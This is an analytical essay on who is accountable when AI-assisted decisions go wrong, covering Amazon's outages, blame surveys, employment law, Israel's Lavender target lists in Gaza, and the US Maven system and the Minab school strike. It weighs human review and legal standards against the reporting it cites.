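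Amazon again blamed user error and said the cause of the 2 March failure, if that is the failure it meant, was "unrelated to AI". This is hard to accept when its own explanation is that an engineer followed an AI tool's advice. Checking the wiki would not have helped, because it contained the same wrong information. To catch the mistake, the engineer would have had to know that the page was out of date or ask whoever maintained the system. Amazon also conceded that its systems had let the error have "broader impact than it should have", which places some of the fault with whoever designed them.

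An internal Amazon briefing note for a meeting of engineers listed "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" among the factors behind a series of incidents, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Roytburg adds that, according to the newspaper, someone removed a reference to AI-assisted changes from the note before the meeting.

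The new review rules are also partly in dispute. According to the note, junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’* that Amazon denies having this requirement. There is less doubt about a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical retail systems (Canadian Occupational Safety, *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*). Engineers had to document each change, get two people to review it and pass automated reliability checks.

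Those rules applied to critical changes whether or not AI was involved, which seems right. They would have caught both the procedural lapse of 5 March and the bad advice, and nobody had to settle how much AI was to blame. But reviewers also need time. A few weeks after Amazon eliminated 16,000 corporate roles, several engineers had told the Financial Times that they were handling more urgent incidents each day because of job cuts. Amazon disputes that the cuts led to more outages. Even if it is right, adding a second reviewer may not help when both are tired and trust the same wiki.

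### Whom workers blame

A September 2026 survey offers some evidence on how workers assign blame. *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) reports the results from 514 Americans in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades, surveyed by TRADESAFE, a US supplier of safety equipment. Participants read about a safety procedure that contained a mistake, and the survey randomly varied who had written it. When the procedure was an unreviewed AI draft and a worker was seriously injured, 28% blamed the company's leaders, 28% blamed the safety department and only 9% blamed the employee who had handled the document.

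| Who produced the faulty procedure | Blamed leaders or the safety department |
|---|---|
| AI, with no review | 56% |
| A person | 49% |
| AI, followed by a review | 39% |

If the three groups were the same size, each had about 171 people, and a gap of less than about 10 percentage points could easily be chance. The gap between the first two rows is too small to show that people judge AI-written procedures differently. The 17-point drop when someone had reviewed the AI's draft is more likely to be real. It suggests that the people in charge are blamed less after a review, even when the reviewer misses the mistake. Some of the blame may move to the reviewer, which would matter to anyone whose job is to approve AI drafts quickly.

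Reviews may also be less common than managers believe. In the same survey, 74% of company leaders reported that someone independently reviewed AI-drafted safety documents, compared with 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals, the people most likely to do the reviewing. Only 18% of all participants knew of a formal policy on who was accountable for an error. TRADESAFE sells safety products and has an interest in making the problem look serious, but that does not explain the gap between leaders' and safety staff's answers.

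Workers' own experience is less reassuring than the 9% figure. IBM surveyed 8,800 employees around the world, and 43% said they take the blame when AI goes wrong, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026). This is compatible with the 9% figure, which came from a survey about who deserves blame in an imagined case rather than who gets it. Of the 1,500 heads of human resources in IBM's study, 41% believed many employees may not feel safe challenging or overriding AI.

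### When an employer may discipline someone

Vanessa Lapointe, a Canadian employment lawyer, told Canadian HR Reporter that employers should treat AI like any other work tool. She considers discipline appropriate if an employee had training, knew the policy and still pasted an invented fact into client work without checking it. She distinguishes this from a mistake by an employee who followed the policy, used their judgment and checked the information. She advises against automatic penalties and says employers must investigate first. In most of the United States, workers have far less protection because an employer can dismiss them for almost any reason unless a contract or a specific law forbids it.

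Disciplining the employee does not release the employer from its own liability. In common-law countries such as Canada, Britain and the United States, an employer must generally compensate people whom its staff carelessly harm in the course of their work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. New Zealand's Commerce Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, reminded companies in November 2026 that using AI "does not shift that accountability", as Tilo (2026) reports in *AI use does not change legal responsibilities, employers told*.

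An employer that has to pay damages for an employee's mistake may be able to recover the money from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that a lorry driver had to reimburse his employer for damages it owed because of his careless driving. British insurers later agreed not to use this right in ordinary cases, and it would be extraordinary to use it against someone whose employer had insisted on the tool that made the mistake. For most workers, the realistic risks are a warning, a poor review or dismissal.

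Employers have a good argument for holding professionals to account. A client who pays a lawyer or an engineer relies on that person's judgment and cannot be expected to know which parts of the work AI produced. Professionals have long answered for drafts by junior colleagues, and it is now well known that AI can invent facts. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up and then stood by it. He wrote that using AI was not improper in itself, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

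Nobody had required those lawyers to use ChatGPT, though, and they could have looked up the cases. A duty to verify is fair when the person has the time, the sources and permission to reject the draft, and an employer that controls these has duties of its own. In *Ayinde* (2025), another case about invented citations, England's High Court similarly called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent such citations.

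An employer could fairly discipline the expert with eight briefings a day for checking none of the claims, since there was time to check 12 in each briefing, or for ignoring an obviously false one. It would be unfair to discipline the expert for missing a plausible error among the other eight claims in a briefing, because the manager who set the target had already decided that nobody would check those.

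## Machine-generated target lists in Gaza

According to Israeli intelligence officers, the Israeli army accepted in advance that it would make some mistakes when choosing people to bomb in Gaza. Six of them told the journalist Yuval Abraham that in the first weeks of the war that began on 7 October 2023, officers approved targets from lists generated by a program called Lavender, often after about 20 seconds each. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies this account. The British defence think tank RUSI notes in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully judge such claims without access to the IDF's systems.

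### From a score to a target

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, describes software trained on the habits of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software searched for the same habits in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Anyone whose score passed a threshold became a potential target. A related system, the Gospel, suggested buildings to bomb. Another, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a flagged man had entered his family's home.

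The officers said that in earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after someone had cross-checked the evidence against each one. After 7 October it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank. That meant tens of thousands of people, far too many to check in the same way.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then gave general approval to use the lists. After that, according to Abraham, officers were expected to treat the software's output "as an order" and did not have to check why it had flagged someone or examine the raw intelligence. They still had to confirm that the target was a man and consider how many civilians the strike might kill. If this is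 accurate, officers were under a mandate close to the strictest kind, because they had almost no grounds for rejecting an identification.

### What a 20-second check could catch

A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. He checked that the person was male, for instance by listening to the voice. The armed groups had no female members, so a woman's voice suggested that the software had made a mistake, such as linking a militant to a phone that his wife now used.

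The check could not detect cases where the software had flagged the wrong man. Officers said that it sometimes picked out police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because they communicated in ways that resembled fighters' communications. It also confused men who shared a name and nickname, and a militant might have given his phone to a son or brother. To catch these errors, an officer would have needed to read the messages, find out who had the phone or consult a second source. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five of the wrongly flagged people was a woman. A perfect check of the target's sex would still have missed the other 80% of errors.

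B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He knew about the 10% error rate and approved the names because the procedure required it, so automation bias does not explain his approvals well. In the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, by contrast, the volunteers overestimated a robot that was answering at random.

He also defended the procedure, saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone there had lost someone. This resembles the case for limiting hiring managers' exceptions, and it deserves serious consideration because grieving officers choosing targets by themselves might have made more mistakes than the software. But the army could have let officers remove names from the list without letting them add any, so that an officer who wanted revenge could not have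 used this power to have more people killed.

### Why 3,700 is not a death toll

At its peak, B. said, Lavender marked 37,000 people as potential targets. If 10% of them were errors, the list contained

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700

people who did not belong on it. This is an estimate of mistaken names rather than of people wrongly killed, because the army did not necessarily strike everyone on the list, and some strikes hit a house after the target had left.

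The estimate of mistaken names is also uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, chance alone could put the true error rate between about 6.6% and 13.4%, or 2,400 to 5,000 names. The check was also for affiliation with Hamas, a broader category than fighters. One source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A checker using the same loose definition would have counted such people as correctly identified.

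Civilian deaths could be far higher than 3,700. Two of the officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. A strike on a correctly identified man could therefore kill his whole family without raising the software's error rate.

### What the army denies

In its statement to The Guardian, the IDF denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who might be one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives the army may attack. Under its directives, analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition, and commanders must then weigh the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians.

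The claim about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by an army officer who headed an intelligence data-science centre. In footage that Abraham obtained, the officer described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and stressed that people made the final decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

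The claim about independent analysis is harder to test, because the IDF was describing its directives and the officers were describing their work. Both accounts could be accurate if someone relaxed the directives in practice. But if nobody senior relaxed them, an officer who checked only the target's voice was breaking them. Junior officers therefore bear more of the blame in the official account than in Abraham's.

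### Minutes, hours or no check at all

The Washington Post's own investigation, published in December 2024 and reprinted by the NZ Herald, drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people and described more varied reviews. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in what the newspaper calls a target factory, and many of them had to vet recommendations from Lavender and the Gospel. Vetting a recommendation could take from three minutes to five hours.

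Two people told the newspaper that the requirement for confirming a Lavender prediction dropped from two pieces of human-derived intelligence to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all. Another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target be male. That person considered it acceptable in wartime to "cut the work in half," but said the problem was that "they sometimes cut all the work."

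Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment, cite this investigation in a footnote on Lavender. They write that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. The Washington Post's reporting only partly supports the first claim. Some reviews took up to five hours, so 20 seconds was not universal, but the accounts of checking only that a target was male, and of missing corroboration, are close to what B. described.

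The second claim is stronger, and Abraham's sources largely agree with it. One told him that mistakes "were treated statistically", and that an officer unsure about a name should go ahead because the overall error rate was acceptable. On this account, the review was short because somebody had already accepted a 10% error rate.

Even with a list this long, the army could probably have checked many more names properly if it had accepted a slower campaign. If 300 people had spent eight hours a day only on Lavender's 37,000 names, they could have given each name half an hour in about eight days, or five hours in 77 days. This calculation is optimistic, because the real staff also had to vet buildings and their unit had cut its Arabic specialists in favour of engineers.

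The estimates of civilian harm also relied on software. One soldier's unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza by comparing the number of phones connected to a nearby mast with the number of people thought to live in the district. If a building's estimated occupancy was 25% or less, it showed green and could go to a commander for a decision. A block that normally housed 80 people could therefore pass with 20 still inside. The method also missed children without phones and anyone whose battery was flat. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that data the army had posted online, apparently by mistake, contained population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. A commander weighing the expected deaths could therefore have been relying on a second doubtful machine estimate.

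### Setting the threshold

The reviewing officers failed if they had the information, time and authority to reject a name and approved it anyway. But if their superiors had told them to accept the list and check only whether a target was a woman, they did what the procedure required, and the errors were a foreseeable result of the policy. In that case, the people who approved the policy should have to explain it.

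The threshold determines how many mistakes a policy will produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that commanders can choose among three minimum scores:

| Minimum score | People flagged | Wrongly flagged | Error rate of the whole list | Error rate among the names added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 5% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 15% |
| 70 | 37,000 | 7,100 | 19% | 30% |

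Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 adds 17,000 people, 5,100 of them by mistake. Anyone relying on a sample check done at 80 would still expect 90% accuracy, although 30% of the new names are wrong. An officer reviewing one name at a time could not correct this, and might not know that the threshold had changed.

B. said the threshold changed. On days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores, and superiors shouted at officers to produce more. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to flag civil defence workers and police. It is not clear whether anyone repeated the sample check at the lower thresholds. If nobody did, the 90% figure did not apply to many of the people on the longest lists.

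The pressure for more targets may have started well above the intelligence units. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026), a fierce critic of the war, cites a Yedioth Ahronoth newspaper account of a cabinet discussion two days into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. When told that the army did not have that many approved targets, he reportedly replied, "I don't care about targets", and told the army to bring down buildings. The exchange suggests why someone lower down might have felt pressed to lower Lavender's threshold, though it does not show that Netanyahu knew about the system or its threshold.

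Whoever set the threshold could raise it and had the sample results, so they had the control and knowledge that blame requires. The officers met the same conditions to a lesser degree. B. could not tell which names were wrong, but if he approved 50 in a day at a 10% error rate, he could expect about five to be mistakes. The Patriot crews knew less, because nobody had told them about the faults in their software. B. therefore has less excuse for following his orders than the crews had for following their training.

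The responsibility of the commander who approved a strike is harder to judge. A former senior military official told The Washington Post that reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm. "Everything was treated as the same," another said. The IDF emphasises that commanders make the decision, but a commander who did not know that a name came from Lavender had no reason to ask about Lavender's error rate. In that case, part of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the reports.

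### Investigations, leaks and two convictions

Later reporting has added testimony and some documents without settling the dispute. Internal company information cited in an Associated Press investigation in Fortune (2025) showed that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times as high as before the October 2023 attack. This increase shows how fast the military adopted commercial AI, but it does not show that these companies' models chose targets. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reports that military intelligence was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on the company's servers.

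Abraham also revealed an internal Israeli intelligence database implying that 83% of Gaza's dead were civilians, which he discusses in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*. Even if that figure is right, it does not measure Lavender's accuracy, because it includes people killed beside a correctly identified fighter and people killed in attacks that did not involve the software.

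In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Israeli army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. According to +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and place ultimate responsibility on Israel's political and military leaders. In the Reuters report *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026), officers describe an AI-assisted system that drew on thousands of hacked phones. They say the words "daddy's home" on a child's phone could be enough to trigger a strike.

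The film corroborates the 2024 article less strongly than one might expect from the number of interviews, because Abraham worked on both and the filmmakers say they had already published some of the testimony as articles. The Washington Post's separate reporting is better evidence that officers sometimes checked only a target's sex.

The IDF rejected the film's allegations and said that nobody could verify who the anonymous speakers were or whether they had served. In a longer reply, which Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, the IDF said that only authorised intelligence officers identify targets and that its directives never automatically permitted a fixed number of civilian deaths. It added that the interviewees mostly knew the early, intelligence stages of a longer process. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, likewise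 argues that intelligence and estimates of civilian harm informed operational decisions but were not the decisions themselves.

That objection is fair against any claim that the software ordered strikes, but it is weaker against the claim about mistaken identity. People at later stages can catch a wrong name only if they re-examine the evidence about who the person is, and planners choosing a bomb or weighing civilian deaths may take the identification as given.

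There is no public sign that anyone has been punished for a decision about Lavender. In *Israel’s military ‘justice’ system is working exactly as intended*, Owen (2026) counts two soldiers convicted of harming Palestinians since October 2023. In August 2026 the army announced criminal investigations into two of five prominent incidents: the killing of the child Hind Rajab with relatives and paramedics, and the killing of 15 medical and rescue workers. It declined to open criminal investigations into the other three. Owen does not link any of the five to Lavender.

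Owen works for Yesh Din, an Israeli human rights group that has monitored the army's review body for years. By the group's count, the army referred 664 incidents in Gaza to that body in the decade before the war, and only 41 (6%) led to criminal investigations. The IDF says its own assessments have prompted reviews of hundreds of incidents during this war. But a body that examines incidents one at a time is badly suited to judging a threshold, because each mistaken strike may look like one of the errors the policy allowed for, and nobody asks whether the policy should have allowed so many.

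International courts could examine the wider pattern. According to The Washington Post, South Africa's genocide case against Israel raises the question of whether software made crucial targeting decisions. The International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister in November 2024, but mainly over the denial of food and other essentials to civilians. Israel argues that the court should not interfere because Israel investigates suspected crimes itself. Abraham told Reuters he doubted that Israel would bring anyone to justice without outside pressure.

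The officers who spoke out may face consequences before those who set the policy do. The IDF said in September 2026 that soldiers who witness a violation must report it, including those interviewed for the film. *Naza controversy* (Swan, 2026) reports that days later the IDF was considering legal action against the filmmakers. An officer who could describe how the army set its threshold therefore has good reason to stay anonymous, which makes the testimony harder to verify.

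## Maven, the Minab school strike and the law of war

The Maven Smart System, the main American targeting system, mostly gathers information from other sources and helps officers act on it quickly, whereas Israel's Lavender program scored people. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab. A US database still listed the school as part of a naval base. Officials blame the outdated entry. Critics agree that the entry was wrong but argue that fast targeting software made people less likely to notice the error.

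### From a click to a strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage, because analysts who watched screens all day grew tired and missed things. The software company Palantir supplies the current system, which puts satellite and drone images, radar signals, electronic communications and other data on a single map.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated Maven's targeting sequence in March. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, a user clicks on an object to record it as a detection and move it into a workflow. The software then proposes ways to attack the object, and the user picks one and passes it on for action. In Iran, the proposals covered the direction of attack and which munitions to use, according to the Arms Control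 Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The process can now take minutes instead of hours.

Albergotti (2026) reports in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can also suggest targets and help staff rank them. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets within Maven on the first day of the war.

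Maven is a decision aid because a person chooses at each stage. But an officer choosing between two missiles has usually already accepted that the building is a target, so an error at the start can pass through several human decisions without anyone rechecking it.

Outsiders can't easily judge how accurate Maven is. Military Times cites Pentagon data, reported by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The software has probably improved since then. The figures also measure how well it recognises objects in images, whereas the Minab school was on an old list.

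### What the Feinberg memo required

On 9 March 2026, nine days after the strike, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a four-page memo directing the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. That status gives a system its own line in the defence budget and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. Most of the memo's almost two dozen instructions were administrative, such as moving responsibility for Maven from the agency that handles satellite imagery to an office under Stanley, and moving its contracts to an existing Army agreement.

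Feinberg also wanted to make AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone" of the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors, weapons and commanders, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*. But none of the instructions DefenseScoop describes orders anyone to accept Maven's recommendations. They do not even require anyone to consult Maven before deciding, as Kentucky required its bail judges to consult a prediction.

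Officers may still come to depend on Maven because the alternatives disappear. In September Stanley said that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reports that every US combatant command uses it. Having one screen instead of nine makes it easier to notice things, but it also leaves an officer with fewer other systems to check Maven against. Stanley was speaking before the deadline for the formal transition, and there is no clear public confirmation that the Pentagon met it.

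Maven's new status as a program of record could also make it safer to use. Emelia Probasco, who co-wrote the 2024 study of automation bias in Patriot and Aegis crews, told DefenseScoop that Maven had lacked formal training because it did not have that status. She also said that it had grown because people like it, which does not suggest that commanders had to force it on their staff. But a former senior defence official worried that after the change the military could start "doing targeting off of it" instead of using it to propose targets for people to review.

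### A school in the target database

The building that became the Shajareh Tayyebeh school once stood inside a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down, and the site gained three public entrances. A painted sports field and blue and pink walls also marked it as a school. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the target database, continued to list it as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command reportedly used that entry to create the strike coordinates.

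At least one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and congressional auditors had pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

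A former DIA analyst told a Sky documentary that such neglect was normal, according to *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026). The analyst said the agency's rules called for staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but staff had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. Analysts routinely warned senior staff that records had gone years without review, and leaders considered this level of maintenance acceptable.

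CNN's sources say that critical databases carried warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Analysts could not update all the files in time, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not published a finding that would confirm or contradict them.

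Early accounts disagreed about what the building was supposed to be. One person said the target list identified it as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A third said there was "some confusion on why it was on the target list". If officers were also unsure before the strike, they could hardly have checked whether the reason for attacking the building still applied.

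The first missile struck during morning school hours. The head teacher reportedly moved surviving children to a prayer room and called their parents, and a second missile then hit that room. Accounts differ on how many missiles struck the school and how much time passed between them. The timing matters legally because a long enough gap would have given someone a chance to stop the second missile.

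The death toll is also uncertain. Woodcock and Dorsey give at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) gives at least 175. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, including 168 children. Frankel's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), written for the Associated Press, describes the strike as the deadliest reported of the war, which is true even at the lowest count.

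### What a reviewer could have seen

A reviewer with a recent satellite image and an internet connection could have found the school, which had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings. Comparing an old image with a new one would have shown the fence and the separate entrances.

Albergotti's sources describe two chances to do this. The base was a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance, and military lawyers can scrutinise lists of such targets. People would also have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had seen anything odd, they would normally have asked for software to compare images pixel by pixel. The Decoder also mentions an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. It is unclear whether anyone requested the image comparison or the intelligence check.

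The lawyers probably could not have caught the mistake by themselves because, as Just Security points out, a legal review based on the same DIA entry would not have revealed the error. Several people may have approved the target, but if they all relied on one record, their agreement added no more evidence than the second radar did in Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown.

Commanders mainly need current information on the sites they are about to attack, and checking those would have taken far less work than keeping the whole database current. If the database held 200,000 Iranian sites, revalidating each one every five years would mean checking 40,000 a year, or about 160 every working day. Spending half an hour on each of the 1,000 targets that Claude reportedly suggested on the first day would take 500 hours, a day's work for about 63 people. Some targets contain many buildings and would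 take longer, but planners had more than a day. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

An individual officer may have had far less information. If Maven displayed the site as a naval facility and did not show the age of the entry, nothing on the screen would have prompted the officer to search. The West Point cadets resisted most wrong advice when they had a picture to check it against, which an officer looking only at a label does not have.

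### The argument over AI's part

Officials have said that an AI-assisted system was unlikely to be the source of the error. Albergotti's sources say that people compiled the list over decades and missed the changes in the images. They add that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the base at Minab was a known, fixed site. On this view, AI might have saved the school, because software can compare more images and search more public records than any team of analysts.

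The US military has made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence staff relied on outdated maps. An intelligence officer doubted that the building was the right target and tried to say so beforehand, but the attack went ahead.

Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI may not have created the false information about Minab, but they object that fast systems carry old data forward and leave people less time to question it. They value friction, meaning the delays in which someone might doubt the data and check it again. Just Security makes the related point that Maven may have given an old label a "false aura of analytical confidence".

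Software could increase the harm without adding any errors of its own. Suppose one entry in 500 describes a building that has since become civilian. Staff who prepare 50 targets a day will include such a building about once every ten days. If software lets them prepare 1,000 a day, they will include about two every day. For the same total number of attacks, the number of mistakes will be the same at either speed, but at the faster speed staff will make many of them before anyone can learn from the first.

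The evidence so far fits a mixture of these views. If CNN's sources are right, the people who approved the targets overrode a warning, so at least some people were alerted to the problem despite any failings in the software. Bloomberg reported in September that President Trump had demanded an overwhelming assault in the last days of February, which left less time to compile targets. But it is hard to argue that the mistake was purely human, because the same report said that officials blamed over-reliance on AI, gaps in the information about the site, and cuts to staff who protect civilians.

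AI could have caught the error only if it had access to the analyst's note or the school's website and someone had asked it to check. The military was already using Maven on the day of the strike, and nothing public suggests that it produced a warning about the school.

### Maven's record in Somalia

There is little evidence on whether Maven generally makes strikes safer or more dangerous for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, examines Somalia, where the algorithms arrived at an airbase in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which it cites. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI and finds no evidence that the technology reduced it.

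The main limit on this analysis is that the number of strikes Maven assisted is classified, so nobody outside the military can compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not. Comparing strikes before and after the software arrived gives weaker evidence, because other things changed at around the same time. Trump had relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, and US forces then carried out more of them. More strikes can raise total civilian deaths even if each strike kills fewer civilians on average. For example, if strikes double and civilian deaths per strike fall by a quarter, total civilian deaths rise by half (2 × 0.75 = 1.5).

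The Somali record is therefore poor evidence that Maven caused more deaths. It is more useful against the claim that AI has already made American targeting more precise, because the people making that claim need to support it and the military has the records that could settle the question.

Shabibi also describes one strike in which Maven's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, who lost an arm in the strike, said that he and the two friends it killed were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people misjudged who was in it.

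### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. What is feasible depends on the time, resources and conditions. The United States never ratified the treaty, but according to Just Security, the rule binds it as customary law, which arises from what states generally do and accept as an obligation. The treaty also requires attackers to presume that a school is not being used for military purposes if there is doubt.

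A captain in a targeting cell might see the school marked on her screen as a naval building. She might have ten minutes to review it, with no access to the 2019 note and no way to see how old the entry is. If she also has no practical way to request a recent image or send the target back, she may have done everything feasible. The presumption about schools does not help much either, because it applies only when someone has a doubt, and she has none after seeing the label.

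Her superiors have much less of an excuse. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had a minute to react to what looked like an incoming missile, but the United States chose when to attack Minab. Planners who give an officer ten minutes cannot fairly cite that limit as the reason nobody could check. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Just Security likewise finds the strike hard to reconcile with that rule, because the building was stationary and its conversion was visible in unclassified images.

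### Reasonable mistakes

Commanders can act only on the information they have, so the law allows for reasonable mistakes. A sincere belief is not enough if a reasonable commander would have checked further. The United States holds that an attack based on a reasonable, good-faith belief is lawful even if the belief proves false. Just Security takes a somewhat stricter view, treating a strike on a civilian building as a violation on its face, though an honest but negligent mistake may reduce the blame.

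The captain's mistake was probably reasonable if, according to her instructions, the DIA had validated the entry, but much less reasonable if the screen showed that the last review was years old. A system designer's decision about whether to display the review date can therefore change an officer's legal position.

Woodcock and Dorsey fear that the reasonable commander standard will become less demanding. If every officer approves targets in minutes, a court may come to consider that reasonable. Medical negligence law has a similar weakness when it judges doctors by what other doctors do. But a reasonable commander need not be a typical one, and habitually ignoring warnings does not become reasonable just because everyone at a headquarters does it.

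### When a mistake becomes a crime

A war crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as an unlawful attack. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, the relevant crime is "intentionally directing attacks" against civilian objects. Just Security argues that neither negligence nor gross negligence is enough, and that an error caused by an old database entry falls well short of the required intent. The captain believed she was helping to attack a naval base, so on those facts she committed no crime under the statute.

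Other lawyers consider recklessness enough for a war crime. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had also accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians, notably in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić.

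If recklessness is enough, the bypassed warnings are very important. CNN reported them after Just Security published its analysis in March. Seeing a warning that an entry is severely out of date is not the same as knowing that the building is now a school, so it does not prove intent. But someone who sees such a warning about a building in a town and approves the strike anyway has knowingly taken a risk. If the warning never reached the captain, she did not knowingly take that risk.

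Prosecutors would also need a court with jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court. The United States has its own war crimes statute, but according to Just Security it exempts collateral damage and lawful attacks.

Dereliction of duty is a more likely charge. Under Article 92 of the US military code, prosecutors must show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. They need not prove that the person wanted to harm civilians. Under US targeting doctrine, officers should review intelligence from all sources and not simply accept an inherited label. The captain could answer that Maven gave her no way to carry out that review. That defence would be harder for someone whose job was to update the entry, or who read the warning and dismissed it.

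### Commanders and subordinates

Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. Just Security writes that the Rome Statute requires a commander to have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but that is the statute's test for civilian superiors. For military commanders, it is enough that they "should have known", a lower standard that would make the neglected database more relevant.

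Command responsibility may still not apply to Minab, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. If the captain and her colleagues were honestly mistaken, there may be no crime for their general to answer for. Court cases based on the doctrine can therefore fail when one office has the warning and another, unaware of it, launches the strike.

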